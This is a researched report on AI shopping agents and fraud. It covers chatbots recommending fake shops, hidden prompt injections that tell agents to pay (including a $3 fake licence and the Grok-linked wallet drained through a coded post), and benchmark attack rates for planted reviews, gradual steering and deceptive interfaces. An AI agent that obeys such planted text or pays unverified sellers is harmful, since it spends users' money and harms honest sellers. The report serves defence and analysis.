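News coverage of Black Friday used a higher figure from Podqi. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that more than 18% of the chatbots' answers drew on a "fake, infringing or invalid website". Focal News doesn't explain why this is twice the 9% figure. The wording might cover sites that a chatbot consulted without showing them to the shopper, or the two figures might come from different sets of answers. The 9% figure is safer to use because Antipov describes how Podqi arrived at it.

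Netcraft, another security company, found a lower rate when it asked four AI services about the login pages of large banks and retail brands. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the results. These questions are probably easier than asking where to buy a small brand's clothes in another country, because large companies usually have one well-known login page.

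### The sheep sweater

A chatbot can also find warnings about a shop and give them too little weight. *Cozy Sweater, Cold Scam* describes an advert that Squire, who researches online threats at the security company F-Secure, saw in a respected news app. It showed a green sweater with sheep on it and claimed that an elderly craftswoman was retiring and selling her last stock at 70% off. Squire recognised the shop as part of a well-documented network that sends buyers overpriced junk or nothing at all.

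She described the sweater to ChatGPT's Shopping Research feature, which OpenAI had launched a few days earlier, and gave part of the shop's name. ChatGPT found the shop, repeated that the sweater cost $59.99 instead of $199, and added that only six were left. It mentioned some negative reviews and recommended paying by credit card for the buyer protection.

Squire had led ChatGPT to the shop, much as Guardio led Comet to its fake Walmart, so her test doesn't show that ChatGPT would have recommended the shop to someone who just wanted a sweater. She also didn't buy anything. But ChatGPT had seen the negative reviews and still presented the sale as a bargain, which is more worrying than if it had failed to find them. Its advice about credit cards was sensible, but not ordering from a suspect shop is safer than relying on buyer protection.

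### Who paid

The best-documented loss is small, at $150. In Tom's Guide's *I got scammed out of $150 shopping via ChatGPT*, published in June 2026, the site's AI editor, Amanda Caswell, describes ordering a swimsuit and shorts from a website ChatGPT had recommended, which she took to be the official site of a popular swimwear company. When nothing arrived, she contacted the real company, which had never received her order.

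Later in the article, Caswell confusingly writes that "the store" was legitimate but that the swimsuit was not available anywhere else. She may have meant that the brand was real. Her account of the order is otherwise clear, and she chose the goods and paid for them herself.

OpenAI told Tom's Guide that it knew of "a small number of potentially deceptive sites" in ChatGPT's shopping results. It said it had acted on those it had identified and was improving its safeguards. It did not say how many sites it had found or how many people had bought from them. After Podqi's study, OpenAI and Google said they were still working on accuracy and on protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no service is perfectly accurate.

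| Case | How the fake shop came up | Who paid | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardio's fake Walmart | Researchers opened it in Comet | The agent, on some runs | None, because it was a test |
| Caswell's swimsuit | ChatGPT recommended it | The shopper | $150 |
| Ask Silver's clones | ChatGPT linked to them | Shoppers, according to press reports | No total found |
| Squire's sweater | A researcher asked ChatGPT about it | Nobody | None |
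| Podqi's risky sites | Researchers asked where to buy brands | Nobody | Not measured |

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of an agent paying a fake shop run by scammers. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), published on 26 November, could suggest otherwise, because it warned that AI agents often can't tell convincing copies from real shops. The evidence that Focal News relays from the story is Podqi's study of chatbots' answers and a count by the data company Spokeo, which had found 65 fake shops imitating 60 brands by 15 November. The count shows that there are plenty of fake shops for an agent to find, but neither source shows an agent paying one.

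Surveys can mislead in the same way. CyberSec24's *AI-Generated Fake Stores Target Holiday Shoppers* (2026) cites a survey by the security company Malwarebytes in which 28% of consumers had experienced an AI-related shopping scam in the past year. Examples include goods that looked nothing like their pictures and professional-looking shops that never sent an order. "AI-related" seems to refer mainly to the scammers' use of AI, and respondents could have encountered these scams without ever using a chatbot.

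The lack of a confirmed case is only modestly reassuring. Few people let agents pay, and some agents hand the checkout back to a person. A victim might also not know, or not think to mention, that an agent had entered the card number, and the bank would probably see an ordinary card payment to a dishonest merchant. Such losses could occur for some time before anyone counted them separately.

Both steps needed for such a loss have happened, however. Chatbots have recommended fake shops outside of tests, and an agent has entered card details in a fake shop during a test. Agents other than Comet have also judged sellers poorly. In *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (2026), Manic reported that nine models bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of 6,156 test runs.

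### What a person might notice

Consumer advice about fake shops is mostly to look for details that seem out of place. Caswell recommends checking whether the web address matches the brand, whether the discounts are implausibly large and whether the shop gives a phone number or postal address. She also distrusts strange writing, reviews that appear only on the shop's own site, pressure to check out quickly and shops she can find only through an AI assistant.

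Price is a particularly useful clue for well-known brands. An expert interviewed in the University of Virginia's *Q&A* says that many of these brands forbid retailers from selling below a certain price, so a price far below everyone else's almost certainly signals fraud.

An agent may have all this information and still not use it. Comet had the fake Walmart's address, since a browser needs one to open a page. But its task was to buy a watch, and it didn't need the address to choose which button to click. Urgent messages about low stock can even help the shop. ChatGPT passed on the claim that only six sweaters were left as if it were useful information, though a wary shopper might have found it suspicious.

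The user may never see the page. Even when a chatbot only answers a question, it can leave out clues that a list of search results would show. Netcraft's *Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* argues that such answers often lack signals like a verified address or a descriptive snippet, while users have learned to trust them. In its example, someone asked Perplexity for Wells Fargo's login page, and Perplexity listed a fake page, hosted on a free Google website service, above the real one.

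Agents should be compared with real shoppers, who can also miss the signs of a fake shop. Caswell writes about technology for a living and did not notice that the site was fake. The goods were half price, which seemed good to her but not suspicious. When she looked again, she found the site well written and professional, although it had no contact section. As AI tools make fake shops cheaper to build and easier to polish, bad spelling and crooked logos will probably become less useful warning signs for both people and agents.

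### Checks that don't depend on appearance

Guardio recommends giving agents the protections people already have when they browse, including phishing detection, address reputation checks and warnings about addresses that imitate a brand. These checks rely on facts about a site that a scammer can't change by improving its design.

Comparing the shop's web address with Walmart's official one would have been the most direct way to stop the purchase from the fake Walmart, and ordinary software can do this. The same check would probably have saved Caswell's $150, since she was able to contact the real swimwear company. The list of official addresses should come from a reliable source rather than a language model's memory, because the chatbots in Podqi's study invented regional shops.

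This check is less useful for small sellers that aren't on any list, and it needs care when a brand has closed. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* repeats advice from Report Fraud, a British reporting service, to visit a retailer's website separately if a link seems doubtful. That works for Dunelm, but a Russell & Bromley customer who followed the advice might search for the official site and find the clone again. A useful list would have to record that the brand no longer has its own site.

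The age of a web address can help an agent judge an unknown seller. Squire lists a recently registered address as a typical sign of a shopping scam, and an agent could look up the registration date every time, which few people would bother to do. But honest new shops also have new addresses, and scammers can buy old ones or put a page on an established service, as with the fake Wells Fargo page on Google's service. So a recent registration is a better reason to ask the user than to refuse the purchase, and an old one is weak evidence that the seller is honest.

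Reputation lists are good at catching scams that have already had victims. The shop that sold the sheep sweater belonged to a known network, so a list could have identified it. Squire criticises ChatGPT for not checking scam databases thoroughly before recommending an unfamiliar seller. New shops are harder for lists to catch. Squire writes that scammers can rename and relaunch their shops faster than the databases can keep up, and Safe Browsing had missed a phishing page that was several days old.

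Each check misses different shops, so an agent would need several, and a sensible way to handle disagreements between them. It could pay a seller whose address is on a trusted list and refuse one on a scam list. In all other cases, it could show the user the address, its age and the price at other shops. Asking the user to approve a picture of a watch and a total would add much less protection, because a fake shop can get both right.

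Where the checks run also matters. If the model only receives the results as more text, it may discount them, as ChatGPT did with the negative reviews. Software that controls the saved card could instead withhold it until the seller has passed the checks or the user has approved the address. Comet could then have misjudged the fake Walmart and still had no card number to enter.

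## Web pages written to make agents pay

In 2026, security companies found several websites with text telling AI agents to spend money, unlike Guardio's fake Walmart shop, which contained no instructions for the agent that bought from it. There is no public evidence that an agent has followed such instructions on a web page outside a test. In May 2026, however, an attacker got AI agents to send cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 or more by using posts on the social network X instead of a web page.

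### Requests for money

Three companies that sell security products published examples. In March, Unit 42 described four pages aimed at payments, along with the scam advertisement written for AI reviewers. In April, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, written for Forcepoint, listed two aimed at payments. In July, Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described a page that sold a fake software licence.

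| Requested action | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribe the user to an AI service's paid plan | Not given | Unit 42 |
| Make a donation (two sites) | Not given | Unit 42 and Sewani, one site each |
| Buy running shoes | $45 | Unit 42 |
| Send money to a PayPal account | $5,000 | Unit 42 and Sewani |
| Buy a developer licence | $3 | Zscaler |

Adding up the three reports would count some pages twice. Unit 42 and Sewani found the $5,000 request on the same website. The running-shoe site also appears in Zscaler's list of ten sites linked to the fake licence, which suggests that whoever ran that campaign had been active since at least March.

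Unit 42 rates such pages by what their authors seem to want. Pranks and nonsense output are low severity, attempts to bias hiring decisions or reviews are medium, and attempts at financial gain, including unauthorised transactions, are high. Attempts to destroy data, crash systems or extract secrets are critical. Unit 42 chose this approach because it had little information about which attacks worked, so a severe rating doesn't mean that a page is likely to succeed.

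Unit 42 first reported the scam advertisement in December 2025, and it is also rated high. The page sold "military" glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments, and it contained 24 separate injection attempts. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed success. If a company's reviewing agent had approved the advert, the losses would have fallen on the human shoppers who then saw it, so such an agent can put customers at risk even if it has no access to money.

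### Pranks, marketing and theft

It is often hard to tell whether a page's author expects to receive any money. The $5,000 request specified the amount, the payment link and the steps to take, and Sewani argues that this made it ready for immediate use. But such details take only a minute to write. The PayPal account has the same name as one of the two websites where Unit 42 found the text, so the site's owner probably wrote it, possibly as a joke or an experiment.

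The subscription page could be pushy marketing, because it promoted what seems to be the service's own paid plan. An agent that obeyed it would have taken the user to a Google login. The donation pages are also ambiguous, since a site's owner might want donations for the site itself.

Most of the ten payloads in Sewani's list did not involve payments. One would have made AI summaries promote a blog's author, and another would have replaced an answer about the page with a poem. Sewani concludes that every case ends with a real-world action, but doesn't identify an agent that obeyed any of the ten or a person who lost money. All ten payloads are live, but some were probably written for fun.

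### How common they are

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a broader search, using Common Crawl, a public archive of the web whose monthly snapshots each contain 2–3 billion pages. Google first looked for phrases typical of prompt injections. Most matches were harmless, often in research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google had its Gemini model judge whether each passage belonged in the surrounding document. People then reviewed the results.

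Google found pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote businesses and attempts to keep AI agents away. Its malicious category covered stealing data and destroying files. Google didn't list payments as a category. Most of the injections were unsophisticated, and Google thought the commands to delete files were unlikely to work.

The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The category covers data theft and destruction, so its growth is not direct evidence of an increase in pages written to make agents pay.

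For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Two further sources brought the total to 15,387 injections. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce rubbish. Thousands of others were meant to protect content from AI or to detect bots. Only 13 were attempts to extract secrets or internal instructions, and the study had no category for payments.

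Unit 42 classed 14.2% of the attacker intents in its data as data destruction, whereas Khodayari and colleagues found 157 injected commands, about 1% of their total. The two categories don't match exactly, but the gap suggests that a security company's detections are a poor guide to the web as a whole.

Both surveys probably missed some requests for payment. They searched for known phrases, and a page that presents a purchase as a routine step might not use any of them. A site could also show an injection only to particular AI agents and a harmless page to ordinary visitors and web crawlers. Payment requests seem rare among the injections that such searches can find, but nobody has a good estimate of their total number.

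Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections they had found, in four formats, and asked only for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models given the page as plain text. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether an agent would have paid. In six runs, a model identified the injection and followed it anyway. Similarly, the agents running the Wall Street Journal's shop accepted board papers they had called fake.

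### The $3 licence

The licence page targeted coding agents rather than shopping agents, but the method could work on any agent that can read web pages and make payments. According to Zscaler, the scammers built a website that looked like documentation for a Python software package. They filled it with search terms so that an agent looking for the package, or for help installing it, would be likely to find the site.

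In text that human visitors would not see, the scammers claimed that the agent could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. The page offered payment by card through Stripe, a legitimate payment company, or by a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, it generated a fake licence key. The site also showed the payment options to people who opened it in a desktop browser, so the scammers did not depend entirely on agents.

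This attack is more plausible than the request for $5,000 because the price is only $3. Developers often pay for access to software, and the charge would be within most spending limits, including the $80 limit on the Journal's second shopkeeping agent. The fake key could also delay discovery, because the agent would seem to have received what it paid for.

Zscaler tested the page on its own agent, which had a web browser and a payment tool. It ran the agent in a sealed test environment without real money and set no spending limit. Zscaler instructed the agent to help developers and to decide for itself which tools to use. It ran the agent with 26 language models, and four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, Llama 3.2 90B Vision Instruct, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

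### What four out of 26 means

The result shows that a page from the live web could lead an agent to pay without the page deceiving the agent's user, which is stronger evidence than finding the page alone. But the payments took place in something close to a simulation, so Zscaler's claim that the test demonstrated "measurable real-world impact" overstates the result.

Four of the 26 models paid (15%), but that doesn't give an attack success rate, because Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model. A model that paid once might refuse on most attempts, and one that refused might pay on another run. The figure also counts every model equally, regardless of how many people use it. The two Llama models date from 2024, but older models can stay in use for a long time because they are cheap and companies have already built products on them.

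Zscaler deliberately set no spending limit so that it could measure the largest possible exposure. A limit probably wouldn't have stopped a $3 payment. Requiring the user's approval would have mattered more. The user might have refused to buy a licence for an unfamiliar package, but might also have approved such a small charge to get the error fixed.

It is also unclear how much of the result was due to prompt injection. The page imitated a seller and displayed a price, so an agent might have bought the licence even without the hidden text, as Comet bought a watch from the fake Walmart. Zscaler doesn't report testing the page without the hidden text or explain why the other 22 models did not pay. Some may have detected the scam, and others may have failed to complete the purchase.

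### An imitation of DeBank

The other campaign Zscaler described imitated DeBank, a website for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text presented the imitation as the official site and told AI systems to rank it first when people searched for DeBank. The text did not ask agents for money. The scammers apparently used prompt injection to get chatbots to send people to the site, whereas ChatGPT had sent shoppers to fake shops without it.

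For this test, Zscaler removed the payment tool, gave the models the contents of web pages and asked which addresses they could trust for DeBank. It tried three conditions:

| What the models saw | Models that accepted the imitation |
|---|---|
| The imitation and the genuine site | None |
| The imitation and other sources, without the genuine site | GPT-5.4 |
| Only the imitation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

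Zscaler reports this as two failures out of 26, but no condition produced more than one. Oddly, GPT-5.4 accepted the imitation only when it had other sources, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it only when it saw the imitation alone. Much of this may be chance, in which case different models could fail if the test were repeated. The results are too limited to rank the models by safety.

The results give some support for comparing a site with a known official address, since that was the only condition in which every model rejected the imitation. Ordinary software would make this comparison more reliably because it doesn't have to weigh the official address against the claims on a page.

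The test may make the models look more careful than they would be in practice, because Zscaler asked them to judge which sites were trustworthy. An agent asked to open DeBank and check a balance might ignore the site's address, as Comet did on the fake Walmart site.

### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have begun advertising software that writes prompt injections. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, published in July 2026, describes tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published in August, draws on Proofpoint's research, so it is not independent evidence of a growing market.

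The advertisements show that sellers expect to find customers, but the tools may not work, since criminals also cheat one another. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an AI system would interpret the injection in one of the PDF files as the seller intended. Proofpoint's examples are attempts to steal financial data, spreadsheets and passwords, rather than to make agents pay.

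A plan to put injections in online adverts may be the greatest threat to shopping agents. An agent could encounter an injection while visiting an honest shop, and checking the shop's address would not help. The same tools could produce text requesting a payment, although Proofpoint does not describe anyone using them that way.

Proofpoint has found that most criminals still target people. It suspects they have little reason to change methods while the old ones work so well, and it acknowledges that most reports of prompt injection come from research rather than real attacks.

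### Whether any of these pages has been paid

The cryptocurrency wallet on the fake licence page had received money, but the payments Zscaler mentioned were larger than the price of the licence. Zscaler thought the scammers might have used the wallet in earlier attacks and did not attribute any of the payments to an AI agent. The payments could have come from human victims or from the scammers' other accounts.

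The wallet alone can't show whether any agent paid, because an agent could also have paid by card. Stripe and PayPal could look for payments to the accounts on these pages, but neither appears to have published any findings. A victim might also overlook a $3 charge or mistake it for a real software subscription.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* nevertheless lists Zscaler's findings as an AI incident "resulting in financial losses". An AI system wrote the entry, which carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry seems to treat the simulated payments as real, as another entry in the database does with Capsule's tests on Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, by contrast, makes clear that the results came from Zscaler's own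 sandboxed tests.

As of early December 2026, no confirmed victim of any of these pages appears to have come forward. There may be victims, but the OECD entry is not evidence of them.

### The wallet controlled through Grok

The best evidence that an agent has paid a real attacker comes from X, where Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, replies to users' posts. Bankr runs an agent called Bankrbot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions and had automatically created a wallet for Grok. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account could control it.

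The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, dates the attack to 4 May 2026. The attacker first gave the wallet an NFT, a unique digital token, which unlocked Bankrbot's transfer tools. A coded message then led Grok to authorise a transfer, and Bankrbot carried it out. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the amount at 3 billion DRB, a little-known cryptocurrency, worth $150,000 to $200,000.

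The attacker returned most of the money. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* quotes Bankr's founder as saying that 80% had been returned and the rest was still under discussion. If the attacker kept the remaining 20%, the final loss was about $30,000 to $40,000. According to the article, the recovery depended on negotiation after the transfer, and a limit set beforehand could have prevented the transfer.

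This case counts as an incident because a real attacker took real assets. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* reports that Grok's own account called it prompt injection. A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Bankr's founder also acknowledged the loss, and the description fits the published sequence of events. It is less clear whether the attacker needed a coded message or could have used a plain request.

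Bankr's permissions were badly designed. A gift from a stranger could expand what the agent was allowed to do, and Bankrbot treated a chatbot's public reply as an instruction from the wallet's owner. Anyone who could influence Grok's reply could therefore use the wallet's authority, another case of the confused deputy. If Bankr had required confirmation of large transfers through a separate channel, the reply alone would not have moved the money.

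Live Bitcoin News compares the theft with an earlier case in which an OpenAI developer's bot misread a transfer request and sent about $250,000 in tokens to a stranger. The outlet attributes that loss to a coding error, so the earlier case belongs with the other expensive mistakes that agents make without being attacked.

The attack on Grok's wallet was also easier to plan than an attack through a web page. The attacker could choose an agent known to control valuable tokens, address it directly and see its replies. An attacker who uses a web page has to wait for a visit from an agent that can pay, without knowing which model it uses or how much it is allowed to spend.

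## How often shopping agents fall for it in controlled tests

Most of the cases so far show that an attack worked at least once, but not how often it works. Guardio and Zscaler, for example, never published how many times they ran their tests. Researchers who build artificial shops can repeat a purchase hundreds of times and calculate an attack success rate. Their rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on the model, the trick and what the researchers count as a success.

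Almost all the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. The rates are therefore a poor guide to which agent to use now, but they are more useful for showing which kinds of attack agents often fail to resist.

### Planted reviews in a working shop

StakeBench, published in June 2026, is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing systems) for prompt injection in online shopping. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran browser agents in an artificial shop where the agents could search, pay and manage orders. For indirect injection, the attacker could write only what an ordinary reviewer or seller could, such as reviews, ratings and product details, and could not change the shop's software or the agent's instructions.

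The researchers wrote 13 templates for indirect injection and nine for direct injection, and adapted each to 12 product categories, which made 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four agents, for 3,168 runs. The agents were two browsing systems, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each paired with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Browsing system | Indirect injection success with GPT-5 | Indirect injection success with Gemini 2.5 Flash |
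|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser | 42% | 69% |
| BrowserUse | 53% | 54% |

Changing the model changed the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser but by only one point in BrowserUse, so a success rate for a language model may not carry over to a product built on it. Direct injection succeeded in 77–92% of runs, but the researchers included it only for comparison, because an attacker who can rewrite the shopper's request already has much more access than a reviewer.

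GPT-5 judged whether each attack had succeeded, using the record of the agent's actions and the final state of the shop. Human reviewers checked a random half of the runs and agreed with GPT-5 on about 91% of them. That agreement is high enough to trust a gap of 27 points, but not a difference as small as 53% versus 54%.

The researchers also started with many more attacks than they kept. After trial runs on other models, they discarded those that were unrealistic, repetitive or hard to score. The success rate of about 50% is for runs with the remaining attacks, and a typical malicious review on a real website might succeed much less often.

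### Which party was harmed

Wang and colleagues counted harm to shoppers, sellers and the platform separately. Attacks on shoppers, including unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaks of personal information, succeeded in about 50% of runs on both browsing systems. Attacks on sellers, such as biased reviews and malicious cancellations, succeeded in 60% of runs on NanoBrowser and 57% on BrowserUse.

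The attacks on shoppers disrupted the requested task in only about 19% of runs, compared with 35–39% for attacks on sellers. This made them harder to notice, because a shopper who checked only that the agent had finished the job would often have seen nothing wrong.

Sellers can lose even when the shopper is satisfied. If a planted review leads an agent to choose one brand of headphones over another, the shopper may get a good pair while an honest competitor loses the sale with no way of knowing why.

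The platform figures, 46% and 48%, are harder to interpret because the researchers labelled every indirect attack on a shopper or seller as harming the platform too. Leaking a shopper's address, for example, also breaches the platform's access rules. The figures average several overlapping categories, so they don't give the share of runs in which the platform was harmed and can't be added to the other rates.

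### What changed the results

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues varied the goal of the planted text. Text promoting a product from the category the shopper had asked for succeeded in 71% of runs on BrowserUse and 79% on NanoBrowser. The rates fell to 31% and 28% for a product from another category. When the goal was something other than a purchase, the rates were 6% and 28%.

These results suggest that a shopper is more likely to end up with the wrong version of what they wanted than with something bizarre. A spending limit would rarely catch the substitution if the two products cost about the same.

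A weak agent can also look safer than it is. BrowserUse obeyed the planted text in 71% of runs when it started from the shop's homepage, but in 97% when the researchers started it on the page containing the text. Judging by the records, the difference probably came from runs in which the agent failed before it reached the attack. As agents get better at navigating shops, the attack's measured success rate could rise even if the agents become no easier to fool.

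To test whether agents notice contradictions, the researchers also paired a review meant to make the agent cancel an order with a star rating that either matched or contradicted it. With GPT-5, the contradiction reduced the attack's success rate from 56% to 19%, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate was 86% either way. An agent's ability to notice such contradictions offers shoppers little protection, because the person who writes a review also chooses its rating.

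Planted content can also be in an image. In a small test with three packs of Diet Pepsi, the researchers changed only the picture of the least popular pack, adding false promotional claims. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When the shop also displayed a low rating for the pack, the agent still chose it in 23% of runs.

### Sellers' claims in a simulated market

The shop in StakeBench was a website, but a shopping agent may also negotiate with a seller's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market with agents on both sides. The buyers' agents searched for a business, asked questions, received offers and paid. The researchers, mostly at Microsoft, invented all the customers and all the businesses (Mexican restaurants and contractors).

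To test manipulation, the researchers changed how businesses described themselves. Besides an honest description, they tried three dishonest sales tactics: fake credentials, invented popularity and scare stories about competitors. They also tried two prompt injections, a basic one and a stronger one that claimed there was an emergency. They then counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

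The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although the stronger injection won an average of 1.6 of the three payments from Gemini in the restaurant market. Injections often redirected all of the payments made by GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, and the ordinary sales tactics also worked on these three models to some extent.

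Each of these averages apparently rests on at most 15 payments, because the researchers ran each experiment five times with three payments at stake each time. The difference between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o is large enough to take seriously, but smaller differences between models may be due to chance.

Another model, Qwen3-14B, gave manipulative businesses very little money because it was bad at making payments at all and sometimes stopped before completing a purchase. As with BrowserUse, a low attack success rate could mean that the agent struggles with the task rather than that it resists manipulation.

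Bansal and colleagues also found a weakness that a seller could exploit without lying. The agents chose the first offer they received 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A dishonest seller with fast software might therefore win its business without any injection, even if an honest seller offered a better price a little later.

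### Gradual steering

An attacker can also spread the planted text over several pages, so that no single passage looks alarming. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks that unfold over many steps, including one called "objective drifting". In the paper's example, a user tells a shopping agent to favour cheaper products. As the agent reads search results and product descriptions, it keeps encountering text that promotes other priorities, such as a particular brand.

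The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent switched to the goal the attacker wanted. An agent that stops considering price may well spend more, but the success rate doesn't measure how much more.

Jiang and colleagues also compared a single planted command with a series of planted messages that led the agent towards an extra task. They made this comparison mostly with general office tools rather than shopping, but it helps interpret the results for gradual steering.

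| Model | Gradual steering | Single planted command | Series of planted messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92% | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 63% | 80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74% | 2% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 | 67% | 51% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16% | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.1 almost always ignored a single planted command but usually gave in to gradual steering. Gemini 3 Flash had the opposite weakness. A good score against one kind of injection is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist another. This is consistent with what Ye and colleagues suspect, that models memorise familiar attacks.

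The lower rates for gradual steering may rest on few test cases. The percentages for GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 match 14, 3 and 1 (Claude's 5%) successful attacks out of 19. A larger set could give the same percentages.

The attacker in these tests also had an advantage over most real sellers. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to write the planted text and revise it based on the agent's responses. A seller normally can't see the reasoning of a stranger's shopping agent or change a product description during its visit. But a seller could practice on their own copy of a popular agent, so the results are not entirely unrealistic.

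### Tricks that contain no commands

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) built seven tricks into an artificial shop, of the kind online shoppers already face, such as misleading pop-ups and unexpected charges. They gave five models 45 shopping tasks and tested every trick on every task with two sets of safety instructions, for 630 runs per model.

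Four of the tricks were pop-ups and banners, and two of those had messages tailored to the shopper's request. A fifth changed the link the agent needed next so that it led to a different page or website. The sixth added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the cart, and the seventh raised the total at checkout by 20%.

One set of safety instructions only warned the agent that websites might be untrustworthy. The other gave detailed rules, such as staying on the site and checking the cart and total before paying. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent did something unsafe under each set, with the short warning first.

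| Model | Tailored pop-up | Changed link | Extra item in cart | Inflated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2%, then 0% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 11% | 100%, then 100% |
| GPT-4o | 83%, then 6% | 100%, then 84% | 100%, then 14% | 100%, then 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100%, then 89% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 27% | 100%, then 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84%, then 26% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 19% | 100%, then 75% |
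| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 100%, then 49% | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 26% | 100%, then 83% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted injections better than any other model in the two previous studies. In this study, however, it clicked on every tailored pop-up before it received detailed rules and on most pop-ups afterwards. Training a model to ignore planted instructions evidently doesn't make it shop carefully.

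The inflated total is the most worrying result for shoppers, because the agent had access to the prices and had been instructed to compare them. GPT-5.1 never detected a 20% increase, though it did better when the researchers raised the total by 50% or 100%.

The detailed rules worked much better than the short warning against extra items in the cart, but GPT-5.1 completed only 9% of those tasks with the rules, compared with 53% with the warning. The model seems to have avoided most of the unwanted items by not finishing the purchase, although in some runs it removed the item and then paid.

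Some of the 100% figures need qualification. Shi and colleagues counted only runs that reached the trick, and Qwen3-VL-Plus completed few tasks of any kind, so its figures may cover few runs. *Before Acting, Change the State* (2026), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, points out that the benchmark specifies no safe way to complete a task once the agent meets a changed link or an inflated total. The agent could pass only by giving up, which is reasonable when the total is wrong, but agents rarely do so.

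The changed link is also less serious than it looks from the figures. The change was invisible in the screenshots, although the agent also received a text description of the page that included the link's real destination. Most people would probably have clicked it too. The agents followed the link, but the result doesn't show that they would have paid a fake shop at the other end.

There is some evidence that agents do worse than people. In *DECEPTICON*, a study of "dark patterns" (designs that push users into choices they didn't intend), these designs steered leading web agents to a harmful outcome in more than 70% of tasks, and people were less susceptible. The success rate against agents can't show whether using one makes a shopper less safe unless it is compared with the rate for people.

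### The fake deal that nine models saw

In the newest of these tests, which Manic published in November 2026, nine models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of their shopping trips. Only Claude Opus never bought it. The published summary mentions a bad offer but no planted instructions, so the 37% should not count as an attack success rate for prompt injection. The test seems closer to Guardio's test with a fake Walmart.

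Claude Opus bought nothing, so the average also understates how often the other eight models bought the fake deal. If Manic divided the 6,156 trips equally, each model made 684, and those eight together bought it on about 42% of their trips.

To measure a trick's effect, researchers need to compare even that figure with results from the same tasks without the trick, because agents also make ordinary mistakes. Such mistakes were common in Visa's test of 22 agents. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, reports that agents from Gemini and Muse, Meta's family of models, scored highest in that test.

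Wang and colleagues also ran a sample of their tasks without the planted text. All four agents disrupted the shopper's task more often with the text than without it, so the attacks caused at least part of the disruption.

### A 1% risk, repeated

A low success rate can still be dangerous if an attacker can try many times. Suppose a planted page succeeds against an agent 1% of the time and the attempts are independent. The agent resists all of 100 attempts with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63%.

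If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | More than 99.9% |

Reducing the success rate from 1% to 0.1% makes an agent much safer for one shopper, but an attacker can expect as many successes as before by making ten times as many attempts. On the web this may take almost no extra effort, because one page can receive thousands of visits.

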